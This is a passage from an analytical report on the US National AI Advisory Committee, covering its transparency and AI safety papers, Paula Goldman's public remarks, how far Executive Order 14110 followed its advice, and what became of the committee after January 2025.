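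Shen and colleagues also doubt that governments will enforce the rules. The proceedings had compared documentation for AI models to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues cite the weak enforcement of those labels as a warning. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A California law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, but it assigns no agency to enforce this, and penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. An honest summary could expose a developer to a much more expensive copyright lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may cost less than complying.

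The third problem is that even accurate disclosure may change nothing, because most people neither understand nor use the information companies must publish.

This is a strong case against laws that promise to protect privacy or copyright through a summary. It is weaker against Jernite's proposal, because Jernite had already told the committee that a minimum standard would be necessary but not sufficient. It is stronger against NIST's draft, because the draft is voluntary. The draft could still help with one of the problems in California, where disclosures are hard to monitor because they have no standard format.

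### The AI safety findings

The Safety, Trust, and Rights group also worked on the committee's AI safety paper of May 2024. The same six members, including Goldman, contributed to both this paper and the data transparency proceedings. The paper grew out of two expert panels on 5 March. According to the agenda (NAIAC, 2024), Janet Haven was to open the meeting and moderate the first panel.

The central finding was that AI safety depends on the people and organizations around a system as well as the technology. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin is making a technical error, but a language model that works perfectly can still cause harm if someone uses it to write a convincing phishing email. NAIAC drew a comparison with the Chernobyl disaster and the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse, in which human and organizational failures played a part.

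The committee found that evaluation of generative AI lagged behind the technology. It cited an estimate that 86 percent of these evaluations measured what a system could do, not how people interacted with it or how it affected society. Safety research made up about 2 percent of all AI research. Even red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had no agreed best practices or standards for reporting results.

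The paper was more balanced on catastrophic risk than the October statement. The committee called the evidence "largely speculative" at that time, but included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in its definition of safety. It also warned against focusing on any one kind of risk at the expense of the others, a warning that would apply equally to focusing only on present harms.

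Unlike the proceedings, this paper included formal recommendations. NAIAC advised the new US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched in November 2023, to develop evaluation standards for near-term and long-term risks and for simple and advanced systems. It also asked for substantial federal funding for safety research, particularly on the social side. The broad definition made it harder to dismiss either discrimination or catastrophe as someone else's concern. But the committee did not rank the risks, so the institute would have to decide what to leave out if funding fell short.

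## Goldman's public remarks and what became of the advice

Goldman published very little about the committee. Her longest remark, an individual statement in the Year One report, is mostly about generative AI. She may have said more in the committee's public meetings, which were recorded on video, but written comments from her on her 2022 appointment or on a particular recommendation are hard to find.

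### Goldman's remarks

The clearest later mention is in a company post from 8 February 2024, two weeks before the panel on data transparency. In the post, Salesforce (2024), Goldman and Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's chief legal officer, announced that the company had joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had set up so that companies, researchers and civil society organizations could work with the institute. They mentioned NAIAC in one sentence, writing that Salesforce "team members" had been partnering with NIST through the AI RMF and the committee. They did not say that Goldman was the team member on the committee, or describe anything the committee had done.

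This description of her seat is slightly misleading. NIST ran the committee, but the advice went to the President and the NAIIO, and Commerce had appointed Goldman as an individual. *Commerce Appoints 27 Experts to National AI Advisory Committee* (Nyczepir, 2022), published on the day of the appointments, also suggested that members represented their employers, describing them as including "representatives" from Salesforce, Google and other organizations. The company post had no disclaimer, but the disclaimer rule covered statements members made in a personal capacity, and a company announcement arguably isn't one.

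The post is close to what Goldman wrote in the Year One report. In both, she wanted business and government to work together to create guardrails for AI. She and Niles added that consumers and businesses still did not trust AI, and that public-private collaboration would be "key" to changing this.

The committee asked more of companies in its own papers. In its October 2023 recommendation on off-frontier systems, it urged companies to apply their voluntary White House commitments to those systems too. Salesforce, Goldman's employer, had signed the commitments that September, so the request applied to it. Goldman and Niles listed the signing among Salesforce's achievements but did not mention the committee's request.

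Goldman discussed the role of government again in an interview about her book *Manage the Machine*, published as CXOTalk's *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*. A viewer asked what regulators should do if every company invents its own AI ethics. Goldman answered that society should set basic rules, such as those against discrimination, and that companies should experiment within them. She did not mention the committee in her answer, so it is evidence only of her views on regulation.

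### The committee's claims of influence

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about five months after the date on the Year One report. In a statement that November, *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023), NAIAC welcomed the order for adopting "major recommendations" from the report. In its second annual report, NAIAC listed its proposals alongside the White House actions it thought corresponded to them. In an undated one-page summary, it listed eight measures and wrote that the order had "operationalized" many of its recommendations.

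An action can correspond to a recommendation by coincidence, but adopting a recommendation means acting on it. Three of the proposals show how far the claim is true.

The appointment of agency AI officers is the best example of the White House doing what the committee asked, though the committee's request may not have been the reason. The committee had asked for an executive order requiring agencies to appoint a senior official for AI. Section 10 of the White House's order directed OMB to issue guidance requiring each agency to designate a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, who would coordinate the agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks. The committee had wanted its senior officials to have much the same duties, plus checking that purchases met the agency's principles. OMB issued the guidance on 28 March 2024.

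The claim about the coordinating council is partly right. NAIAC had proposed an Emerging Technology Council, possibly chaired by the Vice President, that would cover AI and other new technologies. Section 12 of the order created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI policy, including the policies in the order. That council dealt only with AI, and the President's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it. The idea of such a council also predated the committee's report.

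The claim about the AI RMF is the weakest. NAIAC had asked the President for a pilot in at least three agencies, but the order did not include one. In its second annual report, NAIAC quoted the order on the officers and the council but only paraphrased it on the framework, writing that the order called on agencies including the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce to adopt the AI RMF.

That overstates what the two departments had to do. Section 4 required Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It required Commerce, through NIST, to write a generative AI companion to the framework. Both tasks were to write guidance for other organizations, and neither required a department to use the framework on its own systems.

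Section 10 of the order came closer to the committee's aim. It required OMB to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and to base them on the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This was in some ways stronger than a pilot, because it would bind many more than three agencies. But a pilot would also have produced evidence on whether the whole framework worked inside government, and the order included no substitute for that. The one-page summary lists "adopting" the framework "across federal agencies", which goes well beyond what the order says.

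Other matches on the committee's list are even looser. NAIAC had proposed a degree-granting academy for digital civil servants, and it matched this to an instruction to identify where the government most needed AI talent and how to hire it faster. Homeland Security had to review and modernize immigration routes for AI experts. This fits the committee's request fairly well, though the request was so vague that many policies would have.

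It is also hard to show that the committee caused any of this. Many people were proposing AI policies to the White House in 2023, so a similarity between the order and a NAIAC proposal does not show that the drafters used NAIAC's advice. The committee listed the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data, among its successes, but in the passage of the order that NAIAC quoted, Biden described the pilot as consistent with the recommendations of a separate task force. NAIAC had urged the government to carry out that task force's plan, so it can reasonably claim to have added support.

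None of these claims tells us much about Goldman, because the committee made the proposals as a body.

### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as one item in Executive Order 14148. *PCAST*, a page on the work of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives this date and order number. Government Technology credited the revocation to Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, which called for a new AI Action Plan within 180 days and for changes to OMB's guidance on AI.

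The requirement for agency AI officers remained after the order ended. OMB's March 2024 guidance was a separate document, so it stayed in force until OMB replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. The new memorandum put more emphasis on using AI quickly and removing obstacles to it, but it still required each agency to keep or name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. Of the three proposals, this one seems the most likely to have survived into 2026, although the requirement may have changed after April 2025.

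The White House AI Council ended because it existed only under the revoked order. Trump assigned his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to write the Action Plan. The plan, published in July 2025, recommended that a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers be the main place to coordinate the government's adoption of AI. That task is narrower than the coordination NAIAC had in mind, which included trade, labor and domestic security.

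The AI RMF never depended on the order, since NIST had published it nine months earlier, and there was no pilot to revoke. The framework remained voluntary guidance, but the Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Parts of the risk management approach also survived in federal rules, because M-25-21 kept some minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as testing a system before deployment and assessing its likely effects.

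### Advice to the Trump administration

The committee kept working briefly after the change of president. On 28 January 2025, it voted in favor of a draft report for the new administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Goldman's term had about eleven weeks left.

NAIAC (2025) set out ten subjects, from health care to law enforcement, and tied its proposals to executive orders from Trump's first term. It wrongly credited Trump with signing the law that created the committee. Congress had passed that law over his veto, as part of a defense bill.

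Much of the advice repeated earlier recommendations. The committee again asked the President to staff the NAIIO fully, which suggests that the Biden White House had not done enough about the same request in 2023. It again proposed a national campaign on AI literacy and a task force to help small organizations. It also returned to the AI RMF, this time proposing a version for schools that NIST and the Department of Education would develop together.

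In the draft, NAIAC suggested putting a senior official, such as a Chief Technology Officer, in charge of AI and having that official chair an existing interagency committee. It treated the agency AI officers as a continuing part of the government and suggested that they could help agencies that saw AI only as a risk. It did not ask Trump to restore Executive Order 14110 or the White House AI Council. The draft sensibly kept the useful parts of the earlier advice without defending a revoked order.

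Other proposals suited the new administration less well. The committee wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute, and it wanted federal ethics guidelines to build partly on the Biden-era Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) quoted three members on the proposals: Miriam Vogel; Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou, who had led the work on literacy; and Trooper Sanders, who had led the work on jobs. Vogel called the recommendations the start of a dialogue with the administration. The article does not mention Goldman, and the draft does not link her to any of the ten subjects.

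### The committee since April 2025

The committee legally continued after the original members' terms ended. Congress exempted it from the usual expiry rule for federal advisory committees. The U.S. Department of Commerce filed its charter on 13 September 2024, and the charter lasts four years unless it is renewed or ended early.

Membership was the more immediate problem. By May 2024 the committee had 23 members, all from the original 27. In September 2024 Commerce added four people for three-year terms (ExecutiveGov, *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members*, 2024). They were Aneesh Chopra of the health care data company Arcadia, Christopher Howard of Arizona State University, Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward, and Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation. If Commerce neither reappointed the original members nor added anyone else,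 the committee fell below its charter's minimum of nine members in April 2025.

NIST still counted NAIAC as an existing body in April 2025. NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025), scheduled for publication on 18 April, invited nominations for ten advisory committees, including NAIAC. The original members' appointments had reached their third anniversary on 14 April.

On its web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, NIST listed no upcoming meetings and told readers to email for the names of current members. It was still accepting nominations and noted that members might have to advise on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan, such as infrastructure and international diplomacy. The charter calls for at least two meetings a year, but it is unclear whether the committee has met since January 2025 or how many members it has.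 There is little sign of the almost monthly activity of its second year.

The committee's papers have also become harder to find. NIST's list of them links to copies in a web archive rather than on its own site. One document, the October 2024 proceedings on AI and American workers, is available only by email.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, which is separate from the National AI Advisory Committee, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk.

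Goldman has probably left the committee. Her term was due to end in April 2025, and her biography on the OECD's AI site, *Paula Goldman*, describes her membership in the past tense. The notes to an August 2025 podcast episode, Thriving on Overload's *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection* (2025), still describe her as a member. Podcast hosts often reuse old biographies, so this is weak evidence that Commerce gave her a second term.
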